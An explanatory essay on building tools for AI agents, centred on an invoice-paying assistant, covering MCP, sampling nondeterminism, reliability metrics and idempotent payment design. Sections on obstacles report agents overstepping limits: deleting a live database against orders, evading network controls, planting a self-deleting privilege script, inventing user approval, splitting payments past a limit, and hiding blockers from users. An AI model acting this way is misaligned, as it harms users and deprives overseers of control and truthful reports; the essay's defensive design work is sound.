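# Designing interfaces for AI agents that vary and can be redirected by what they read

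## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it judges the task done. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, so it can write a payment instruction but cannot move money or look up a bank balance. To do those things it needs tools, which are operations that software offers to the agent, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment.

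Programs have long called operations in other programs through interfaces, but an AI agent is a new kind of caller. A script is a conventional program whose author wrote its steps and conditions in advance, so it calls an interface only in the ways its author foresaw. An agent works out at run time which operation to call and with what values.

Many of these calls now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools and data to AI applications. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts 5 billion downloads of MCP's development kits, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated build systems fetch the same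 package repeatedly. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives a figure closer to actual use. It reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, but gives no absolute number.

### An assistant that pays invoices

An AI office assistant, for example, has access to a company's mail and accounts. A user types "pay this week's supplier invoices". The assistant has five tools.

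| Tool | What it does | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| `search_inbox` | Lists messages that match a search | Search words, earliest date |
| `read_email` | Returns the full text of one message | Message identifier |
| `get_supplier` | Returns a supplier's record, including the bank account on file | Supplier name |
| `pay_invoice` | Sends a bank transfer | Account number, amount, invoice number |
| `send_email` | Sends a message | Recipient, subject, body |

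The tools `search_inbox`, `read_email` and `get_supplier` only fetch information. The other two change something outside the conversation, and a bank transfer can be hard to reverse.

A programmer scripting the same job would have to decide everything in advance. Every Friday afternoon, the script might search for messages that arrived since Monday from addresses on the supplier list. It would take the amount and invoice number from fixed places in each message, fetch the supplier's record, and pay the account on file if the amount matched a purchase order. Anything else would go on a list for a human. If a supplier changed its invoice layout, the script would fail in the same way every week until somebody repaired it.

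### From request to payment

With an agent, the work starts in the host, the application that runs the model, passes it text and carries out its tool calls. The host first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The context starts with general instructions and the tool definitions, followed by notes on what the agent may do on the user's machine and which folder it is working in, and ends with the user's message. For the invoice assistant, the context at this point contains the company's standing instructions, five tool definitions and one sentence from the user, but nothing about any invoice.

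The host sends the context to the model, which processes it as a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and produces new tokens in response. The output is either a message for the user or a request for a tool. Here it is likely to be a request, and in simplified form it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_inbox",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "invoice",
    "received_after": "2026-11-30"
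  }
}
```

At this stage no search has run. The request is structured text, and the model has no connection of its own to the mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The host then reads the tool's name and arguments, finds the matching code and runs it, using whatever mailbox credentials the company has given the host. The host is ordinary software, and it can reject a call or prompt the user for approval before running it.

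Finally, the host adds the result to the context. An identifier links each result to its request, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains, and if the tool failed, an error message replaces the result. Bolin points out that Codex resends the old context unchanged, with the request and its result added at the end. The model then produces its next output from the longer text.

Suppose the search finds three messages. The model might request all three at once, because a single response can hold several calls, and OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that it will. The full text of the three emails then enters the context. Over the next three rounds, the model requests three supplier records, then three payments, then one email to the finance team with a summary. One sentence from the user has led to eleven calls in five rounds.

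The loop normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. A message such as "I have paid all three invoices" therefore returns control to the user whether or not the money went to the right accounts. The loop can also end because the output reaches a length limit, the model refuses to continue, or the number of rounds reaches any limit the host has set.

Long tasks can fill a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. An invoice assistant that did this while working through a long backlog might make its last payments with only a condensed version of the first emails in its context.

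### The decisions that moved

Set beside the script, the agent's run contains the same kinds of step. The difference lies in who settled each one, and when.

| Decision | In the script, the programmer fixed it | In the agent, the model settles it during the run |
|---|---|---|
| What "this week's" means | Messages since Monday | Invoices that arrived this week, or those due this week |
| How to find them | One search filter | Search words of its own, with a second search if the first finds little |
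| What counts as an invoice | Known sender, known layout | Its reading of the message |
| Whether to look up the supplier | Always, before payment | It may request the record or go straight to payment |
| Which account to pay | The account on file | The account on file, or the one printed in the email |
| What to do about a mismatch | Put it on a list for a human | Pay, skip, or ask the user |
| When to stop | After the last message | When it produces a reply without a tool call |

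Some of these moves only help. A model can read an invoice in a layout it has not seen before and notice that a supplier wrote "statement" where the filter looked for "invoice". The rows about the supplier record and the account number are more worrying, because the programmer had a good rule there and the agent may not follow it.

The programmer can take back some control over these decisions. The programmer still chooses which tools exist, what the code behind each one does, and whether the host runs a given request. Forcing a particular call is harder. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a setting that makes a model call a named tool, but several of the company's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an error when a programmer uses it. With those models, a programmer can switch tools off or write "always check the supplier record first" into the instructions,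 but the model otherwise chooses which call to make. If the check must happen every time, it has to be in ordinary code, for instance inside `pay_invoice`.

### Workflows and agents

A workflow is a middle way between a script and an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 essay by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows from agents by who controls the path. In a workflow, models and tools run through "predefined code paths", while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. In a blog post of the same name, the software developer Simon Willison praises the essay for stating a definition of "agent" and keeping to it. He complains that most people who use the term assume everyone shares their definition.

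In a workflow for the invoices, code would decide the steps and use the model only to read the messages. It would run the search, then ask the model to return the supplier, invoice number and amount from each message. Code would then compare the answer with the company's records and make the payment. The model might still misread an amount, but the comparison can catch the error. In an agent, a misreading can also change which step comes next, so a check that would catch the error may not run.

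Anthropic advises developers to choose the simplest design that works. It says workflows make well-defined tasks predictable, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, though agents cost more and their errors compound. By that standard, paying invoices every Friday is a rather poor use of an agent. The reason to use one is everything else people ask an office assistant to do. For example, the Agentic AI Foundation describes a user who wants help preparing for a meeting, which may require calls to a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a document store. No one will write a workflow for every such request. And once an assistant has general access to mail and accounts, users will ask it to pay the invoices too.

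### What a tool definition contains

The model's knowledge of a tool comes from its definition. For `pay_invoice`, a short one could read as follows:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pays a supplier invoice by bank transfer. Use it only for invoices the company has received. Returns a payment reference.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_number": {
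        "type": "string",
        "description": "Account that receives the money"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount in euros"
      },
      "invoice_number": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["account_number", "amount", "invoice_number"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The description covers what it does and when to use it. The input schema lists each argument, its type, and whether it is required; it uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. The labels differ slightly between systems (the input schema is `inputSchema` in MCP and `parameters` in OpenAI), but the parts are the same.

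The tool's author writes this definition. The host supplies it along with the user's request, and the model provider's software places it in the context. Anthropic builds a system prompt, the block of instructions at the head of the context, from the tool definitions, while OpenAI injects them into the system message. The model therefore reads the definition as text, and according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, what the user asks for and how the tool is described together guide Claude's decision to call it. The host, or a server it passes the request to, executes the call, and the model never receives the code. If the code behind `pay_invoice` did something its description left out, the model could not detect this before the first call, and perhaps not afterward. Whoever writes a description also writes part of the text that steers the model, which matters a great deal when the author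 is a stranger.

The schema gives limited protection. Software can use it to check that `amount` is a number and that `account_number` is present, but not that the amount matches the invoice or that the account belongs to the supplier.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, published in September 2025, describes tools as a new kind of software that reflects a contract between deterministic systems and non-deterministic agents. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, while a non-deterministic one can produce different outputs or actions from the same starting conditions. In traditional software, both sides of the contract are deterministic. A call such as `getWeather("NYC")` fetches the weather in New York the same way each time, even though the weather changes. But when a user asks an agent "Should I bring an umbrella today?", the agent might call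 the weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or first ask where the user is. Any of these could be sensible. Anthropic adds that an agent might occasionally fail to understand how to use the tool at all.

A tool definition is a contract only in a loose sense, because developers can guarantee more about the tool's behavior than about the agent's. The developer of `pay_invoice` can write code that ensures a valid call produces one transfer of the stated amount. For the agent, developers can normally guarantee only that the arguments will fit the schema. The definition doesn't ensure that the agent checks the supplier's record before calling the tool, or that it calls the tool only once.

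### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an assistant use tools that don't belong to the company that built it. It divides the work among three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application itself, and the MCP documentation gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example. A server is a program that offers tools and data, either on the user's own machine or over the internet. The host creates a separate client to exchange messages with each server. The client sends a `tools/list` request to get the server's tool definitions and a `tools/call` request to use a tool (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*). The host merges the definitions from all its servers into a single list for the model and routes each call to the right server. Under the current specification, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to see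 into other servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026).

Suppose the invoice assistant gets its mail tools from one server and gets `get_supplier` and `pay_invoice` from another, which an accounting firm operates. With each payment request, the accounting server receives an account number, an amount and an invoice number. It does not receive the user's instruction or the email from which the model may have copied the figures, so it cannot distinguish a correct payment from a mistaken one.

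The people who build these tools and applications therefore face two problems that someone writing a script could mostly ignore. The caller may vary, so the same request may lead to a different set of calls next Friday. Someone else's text, in the context beside the user's request, may also influence which call the model makes.

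## Why the same request can lead to different actions

If a user types "pay this week's supplier invoices" twice, with the same mail in the inbox, the invoice assistant may make eleven calls the first time and nine the second. The calls can differ because the software that runs the model usually picks each token partly at random. Even when it doesn't, the arithmetic behind the choice can vary slightly depending on how busy the server is. In practice, inputs such as the date, the emails and the order of the search results also change between runs, and the provider occasionally replaces the model.

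### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that developers can set on many models. In a step called sampling, the software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

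Suppose the invoice assistant has just read an email and is about to output the name of its next tool. For simplicity, assume each tool name is a single token and only three have any chance of being chosen.

| Next tool | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_supplier` | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| `pay_invoice` | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| `send_email` | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

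At temperature 1, the assistant pays without checking the supplier's record about one time in four. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token. The formula is undefined at zero, so at that setting software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw but doesn't improve the scores. If the model scored `pay_invoice` highest, the assistant would skip the check every time.

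### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input even with greedy decoding, which in principle should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, reports giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

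The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the total. Suppose each result is rounded to three significant digits. Then 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model can generate different text for the same request because the server's batch size varies. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so a user's output can depend on other users' traffic, although nothing in their requests affects it. Engineers had often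 blamed the parallel cores of graphics processors (GPUs), which may finish in an unpredictable order and so add their numbers in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit.

A difference in the last digit matters only when the top two tokens have almost the same score. It then determines which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterward depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models because they write long intermediate steps before answering, so an early rounding difference can affect more text.

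Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

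Making one request's output repeatable may slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. Total throughput fell by 56% because the server had to run the whole batch through the slower routines. LLM-42 instead generates text at full speed, checks the tokens that need to be repeatable, and rolls back any that fail. *CoRun* (2026) pads every batch to the same size so that the faster routines always divide their sums in the same way. *Vosti* (2026) points out that making the arithmetic repeatable is not enough if the server's scheduler or cache passes different inputs to it. A company that rents a model over the internet controls none of these things, so it should assume that setting the temperature to zero reduces variation but does not remove it.

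### Wording, order and model version

So far the input has stayed the same, but a working agent's input rarely does. The assistant's context will contain different dates and emails on two successive Fridays. Even within one day, a new message can change the order in which `search_inbox` lists the rest. The model computes its scores from the whole sequence of tokens, so changing the order changes the input, just as changing the wording does.

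Most such changes do no harm, but some small ones matter. In its guide to writing tools, Anthropic reports that the choice between a shared prefix and a shared suffix in the names of related tools had "non-trivial effects" on its tool-use tests, and that these effects varied by model. The format of a tool's results also affected performance, and no single format was best everywhere. Claude also kept needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, until Anthropic reworded the search tool's description.

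A new model version changes the scores for every input at once, and the change may be an improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a newer, more capable model can also be worse in a way that matters to a particular application. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company had trained, but reports that it is more prone to destructive actions than Claude Opus 4.8.

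The model can change within a single product. In Anthropic's apps, when Fable 5's safeguards detect certain topics, such as cybersecurity or biology, the app passes the request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Two similar requests may therefore go to different models if only one triggers a safeguard.

### How small differences compound

A different token may change only a phrase in a chat, but in an agent it can change the next action and everything the model reads afterward. If the model searches for "invoice" in one run and "payment due" in another, it reads different emails in each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study that ran six configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on the 500 software tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

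If each of $n$ steps goes as intended with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole run goes as intended with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.99$, that is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. The invoice run had eleven calls, which gives about 90%. At that rate, a job that runs every Friday would depart from the plan about five times a year.

Real runs don't fit the formula closely. An agent sees the result of each step and can repair some mistakes, for instance by trying a better search after a poor one. Errors also tend to fall in the same run. If the model misreads a supplier's name, it may look up the wrong record, pay the wrong account and report the wrong payment, but those three errors spoil only one run. Both effects make the formula overestimate how often runs fail. But the chance of getting a step right may fall during a long run, as the context fills with old results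 or the host replaces them with a summary. The formula still shows that a per-step error rate too small to notice in a short task can make a long one likely to fail.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers measure this variation by running the same task several times. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, traces pass@k to a 2021 evaluation of code-writing models by Chen and colleagues, and pass^k to tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests.

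For a single task that succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent run:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, at least one of eight runs is practically certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only about 43% of the time. A programmer who can test eight versions of a function and keep one that works should look at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. A company paying invoices can't discard bad transfers, so it should look at pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

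The average success rate across a set of tasks is not enough to calculate pass^k. For example, two assistants that each succeed in 90% of runs can have different pass^8 scores. If one has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second assistant is much easier to manage because its owner can find the task it fails and stop assigning it.

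An agent's success can depend on both the task and the run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 19.3% of runs. It passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once, but only 12 (14%) all five times. If every task had the same 19.3% chance of success, the agent would almost never have passed one five times in a row, so the tasks clearly differed in difficulty. But results also varied between runs of the same task, since the agent passed the other 12 tasks on some runs and failed them on others.

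The same work compares models on 50 repeated tasks. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for a GPT Sol model to 46% for Sonnet, so stability depends on the agent as well as the task. When the original run had passed, repeat runs tended to score lower, as you would expect if some of the recorded passes were lucky. This is a good reason to distrust a demonstration that worked once.

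A steady average can hide variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality score barely changed, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. But of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

Variation also makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites the SWE-bench study's calculation that detecting a two-point improvement in the success rate takes about 9 runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. Few developers will run their whole test set 36 times after editing a tool description, so many of the small improvements they see are probably noise.

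An agent's actions can vary even when its results do not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome from consistency of the path taken and of the resources used. In the invoice example, the assistant might pay the right three accounts every Friday but look up the supplier records on only half of those days. It would pass a test that checks only the final payments, but an auditor would find fault because, on the days it skipped the lookup, the payments were right only because the emails happened to be accurate.

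### When an agent meets an obstacle

An agent sometimes does something nobody asked for, often after it hits an obstacle such as a missing file, a failed search or a refused permission. When a script hits an error, it stops or does whatever its author wrote for that error, but an agent looks for another way to finish the task. Random variation explains why two runs differ, but not this behavior, because the agent may well find the same workaround in every run.

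The ability to vary its actions is often what makes an agent useful. Suppose an agent is processing an invoice and `get_supplier` finds no record because the supplier has changed its trading name. The model might search older emails, find the former name and try again, whereas a fixed script would leave the invoice for a human. Anthropic's tool guide encourages a variety of successful strategies and warns developers against writing tests that accept only one.

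Working around an obstacle is a problem when someone put it there on purpose. If `pay_invoice` rejects transfers above €10,000, the model might pay a €12,000 invoice in two transfers of €6,000. Both calls are valid and the supplier receives the right amount, but the payments bypass the limit. A deliberate limit and an accidental fault can produce very similar error messages, and the model may treat both as problems to solve.

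In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which by Lemkin's account held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin was able to restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company moved to separate development databases from live ones. No attacker was involved and Lemkin's instruction was clear, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

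More recent models still do such things, though rarely. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic describes cases that automated monitoring found in its internal traffic from Mythos 5. In one, the model got around a network restriction while acknowledging in its reasoning text that this could count as evading security controls. In another, it lacked permission to edit the files its task required, so it planted a script that would later run with higher privileges, give the model access and then delete itself. The model openly described the script in its final message to the user. In a third, it invented a user message confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. An invoice assistant could similarly invent a human's approval and pay an invoice.

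Anthropic found each of these kinds of behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But one agent run can contain dozens of completions, and a company whose agents produce 100,000 completions a day could see about five such cases daily at a rate of 0.005%.

The same system card reports a test of destructive behavior. Anthropic collected internal sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which Claude models had deleted files, changed production databases or done similar damage without proper authorization. It cut each session off just before the destructive step, let different models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment, and had another Claude model judge the results. Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions, even though it had picked the starting points to provoke this behavior. So a context that had once led to destructive action usually did not do so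 on another try. Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as the earlier Mythos Preview, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to do wider damage, for example to shared databases rather than local code.

Some of these actions surely result from simple misunderstandings that better instructions would prevent. But Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that the model sometimes represents an action as a transgression while carrying it out. In those cases, a clearer rule might not help much.

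An agent's detours are easier to manage if it reports them, but newer models do not always do so. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced them.

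For the invoice assistant, an omission of this kind could be expensive. If an email failed to open and the model used the amount from last month's invoice instead, the user might never find out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also complains that the model often goes beyond its task and misjudges what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of user reactions, not a measurement, but it fits the pattern of a very capable model pursuing the wrong version of a goal.

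### Repeatable output is not specified behavior

Even if a provider removed all the randomness, so that identical contexts always led to identical calls, the company still wouldn't know what its assistant would do next Friday, because next Friday's context will contain emails that nobody has seen yet. Repeatability guarantees only that the same text will give the same result, while a specification such as "for every invoice, the money goes to the account on file" covers a whole class of inputs.

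A program can be perfectly repeatable and still react sharply to a small change in its input. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code, always gives the same code for the same text, but changing one letter produces a code that looks unrelated. Language models respond to small changes far more smoothly, but nobody can list the inputs at which a small change alters which tool the model chooses. For example, an assistant might always check the supplier's record when an email gives an account number, but always skip the check when the email also says "our bank details have not changed". Its developer might have tested only the first email, and rerunning that test would not reveal the skipped check.

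An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* gave each of 13 agents three attempts per task. In one group of tasks, 11 of the agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on about 11% of them. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so less randomness would not have helped those agents.

Deterministic inference lets a developer replay a bad run exactly, which gives them a much better chance of finding out what went wrong. *LLM-42* notes that people today use it mostly for debugging and verification. Some randomness is useful in testing, though, because a single run at temperature zero shows only one path through the task. Twenty runs at the normal temperature might include three in which the assistant paid the account printed in the email.

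## Designing tools for a caller that varies

Even if no email in the inbox is deceptive, the invoice assistant can still pay the wrong account, pay twice or report a payment it never made, because its calls vary from run to run. Although a tool's developer can't choose the model's next call, they can decide which calls are possible, what happens when a call fails and what the model reads afterward.

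### Tools shaped around tasks

Most services have a programming interface made up of endpoints, which are single operations such as "list users" or "create event". Anthropic calls it a common error to turn each endpoint into a tool, though this is the quickest way to connect an agent. It suggests replacing `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event` with one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. With three separate tools, the model has to call them in the right order, carry identifiers from one result to the next and remember every step. In the merged tool, ordinary code does this the same way every time.

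The assistant's `pay_invoice` tool has a related flaw. It takes an account number, which the model may copy from the email instead of the supplier's record. A better version would take the supplier, invoice number and amount, and look up the account number on file itself, so the model couldn't skip that step. However, if a supplier really had changed banks, the assistant couldn't pay until someone updated the record.

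### Names, inputs and identifiers

When two tools do nearly the same job, the model may choose between them by their names or their order in the list. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) describes tests in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to choose among near-duplicate tools by their stated cost or latency. One trained version was correct 70.8% of the time when the right tool came first in the list, but only 16.5% when its costlier equivalent came first. Another version scored 60.5% with standardized tool names and 28.7% with the original ones, because the familiar name belonged to the costlier tool. Larger models may well choose better, but a company that has left an old `pay_supplier` tool beside `pay_invoice` should still remove one of them.

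Names can also collide when a host merges tools from several servers, such as two tools called `search`. The Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts distinguish these tools, for example by adding a server identifier to each name, and that servers list their tools in the same order every time. The fixed order is mainly meant to help with caching, but it also removes a source of variation for models that are sensitive to tool order.

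A strict input schema prevents ambiguous arguments. For instance, Anthropic recommends calling a parameter `user_id` instead of `user` so that the model doesn't supply a name where the code expects an identifier. The current `pay_invoice` always takes the amount in euros, so a model that reads "$4,200" can't specify dollars and may pay €4,200. If the schema also requires a currency from a short list, the server can compare it with the currency on the purchase order and reject a mismatch.

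Many services label their records with UUIDs, long strings of random-looking characters that agents can get wrong. Anthropic found that replacing these with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from zero, made Claude significantly more precise in retrieval tasks because it hallucinated less. But names can be ambiguous. If the company has two suppliers called Meyer, a tool that accepts only a name has to pick one or request clarification, so it is safer to return a readable name together with a short identifier.

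### Results and error messages

Every tool result takes up space in the context, and the model reads it again at each later step. Anthropic describes a tool for the chat service Slack that can return a thread in two formats, which the model selects with a `response_format` argument. The detailed format takes 206 tokens and includes the identifiers needed for further calls, while the concise one takes 72 and contains only the messages. If the model picks the concise format and then needs to reply in the thread, it has to make another call to get the identifier.

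A tool that can return a long list should limit its length and indicate when items have been left out. Claude Code limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default, and Anthropic advises developers to tell the model what to do when a tool cuts a result short, such as making a narrower search. If `search_inbox` returned the first 20 of 57 messages without indicating that there were more, the assistant might pay the invoices it could see and report that it had paid them all.

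MCP divides failures into protocol errors and tool execution errors. A protocol error is a problem with the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, and a model is less likely to be able to fix it. A tool execution error is a failure such as an invalid date or a broken business rule. It arrives as an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true, and the host should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the call. In MCP's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date and returns a message that the date must be in the future, along with the current date. A model can fix the call in one step with that message, but would have to guess what was wrong if it received only "Error 400".

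An error message should also make clear whether the model has hit a fault or a deliberate limit. In the earlier example, the assistant got around a €10,000 limit by paying a €12,000 invoice in two parts. A message such as "Invoices above €10,000 need approval from finance, including when split" would make that less likely but not impossible, so the code behind the tool also has to add up the payments for each invoice.

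### When a payment times out

Valid calls can cause the most serious mistakes. Suppose the assistant calls the original `pay_invoice` for a €4,200 invoice, but the reply is lost.

| Step | At the accounting service | In the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the call and sends €4,200 | The model's request to pay |
| 2 | Sends a confirmation, which never arrives | "Error: request timed out" |
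| 3 | Receives an identical call and sends another €4,200 | The model's second request |
| 4 | Sends a second confirmation | "Paid" |

The assistant then reports that it has paid the invoice, and the supplier has €8,400.

The retry was not stupid. If the first request had never arrived, retrying would have been the right thing to do. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes the difficulty in terms of the actions that are safe after each possible history. Let $h_1$ be the history in which the payment went through, $h_2$ the one in which it did not, and $A(h)$ the set of safe next actions after history $h$. The agent is stuck when both histories look the same to it and

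$$A(h_1) \cap A(h_2) = \varnothing$$

so that no action is safe in both. A better model can make a better guess, but it can't guarantee the right answer, because the information isn't there. The interface can help in two ways. A status query lets the agent find out which history is the real one. Alternatively, the service can make retrying harmless, so that the same action is safe in both.

The usual way to make a retry harmless is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If the service has already acted on a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again.

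Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much each remedy helps. Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes on simulated services, including billing and email, injected faults such as timeouts, and counted duplicate actions in a ledger of what the services had done. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in just 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying.

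Checking failed when the original request was still on its way, because the model found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through. The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of these episodes and in 74% of the episodes in which the network delivered one request twice, a fault that causes no error message.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent always completes a payment within ten minutes if its first request never arrived. To do that, it must resend the request within those ten minutes. Now suppose the first request did arrive but takes an hour to go through. During the first ten minutes, the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, so it resends the request and the payment happens twice.

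Waiting longer works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking avoided duplicates in 84% of episodes and took about 50 simulated minutes per episode. When the services accepted idempotency keys, 92% of episodes succeeded in about one minute.

In a broader comparison, Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without further prompting, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. An unreliable status query can be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated fewer actions without a status query (13%) than with an unreliable one (about 30%), because without one they usually asked a human operator.

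### Propose, commit and check

The repaired payment interface has three tools in place of one.

| Tool | Inputs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `propose_payment` | Supplier, invoice number, amount, currency | Checks the details and returns a preview, but moves no money |
| `commit_payment` | Payment identifier | Sends the transfer once, and returns the first result if called again |
| `get_payment_status` | Payment identifier, or supplier and invoice number | Reports whether the payment is proposed, in progress, paid, failed or expired |

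The preview might look like this:

```json
{
  "payment_id": "pay_7Q2M9K",
  "status": "proposed",
  "supplier": "Harbour Paper",
  "account_on_file": "ending 4417",
  "amount": "4200.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "invoice_number": "1187"
}
```

If `commit_payment` times out, the assistant can call it again with the same identifier, which serves as the idempotency key. If the first call went through, the service returns the original confirmation. If the first call is still in progress, the service reports this and starts nothing new. If the first call never arrived, the service makes the payment. The same uncertainty arises when the accounting service instructs the bank, so that step also needs an idempotency key or a reliable status query.

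Here the server issues the identifier, so the model has no key to invent. In Li's tests of late requests, agents that retried a request with its original key never caused a duplicate in 432 attempts. Duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or made up a new one for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". The server should also return the existing proposal if the model proposes the same invoice twice, since otherwise the model could commit both proposals.

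Some designs derive the key from the request. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key is a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses selected input fields and, by default, recognizes repeats for 24 hours. A time limit suits a support ticket, because a customer may report the same problem again next month. But if the assistant found last week's invoice in the inbox and tried to pay it again, a 24-hour limit would let the second payment through. For invoices, the better rule is to allow one payment for each combination of supplier and invoice number, with no expiry and a separate procedure for installments.

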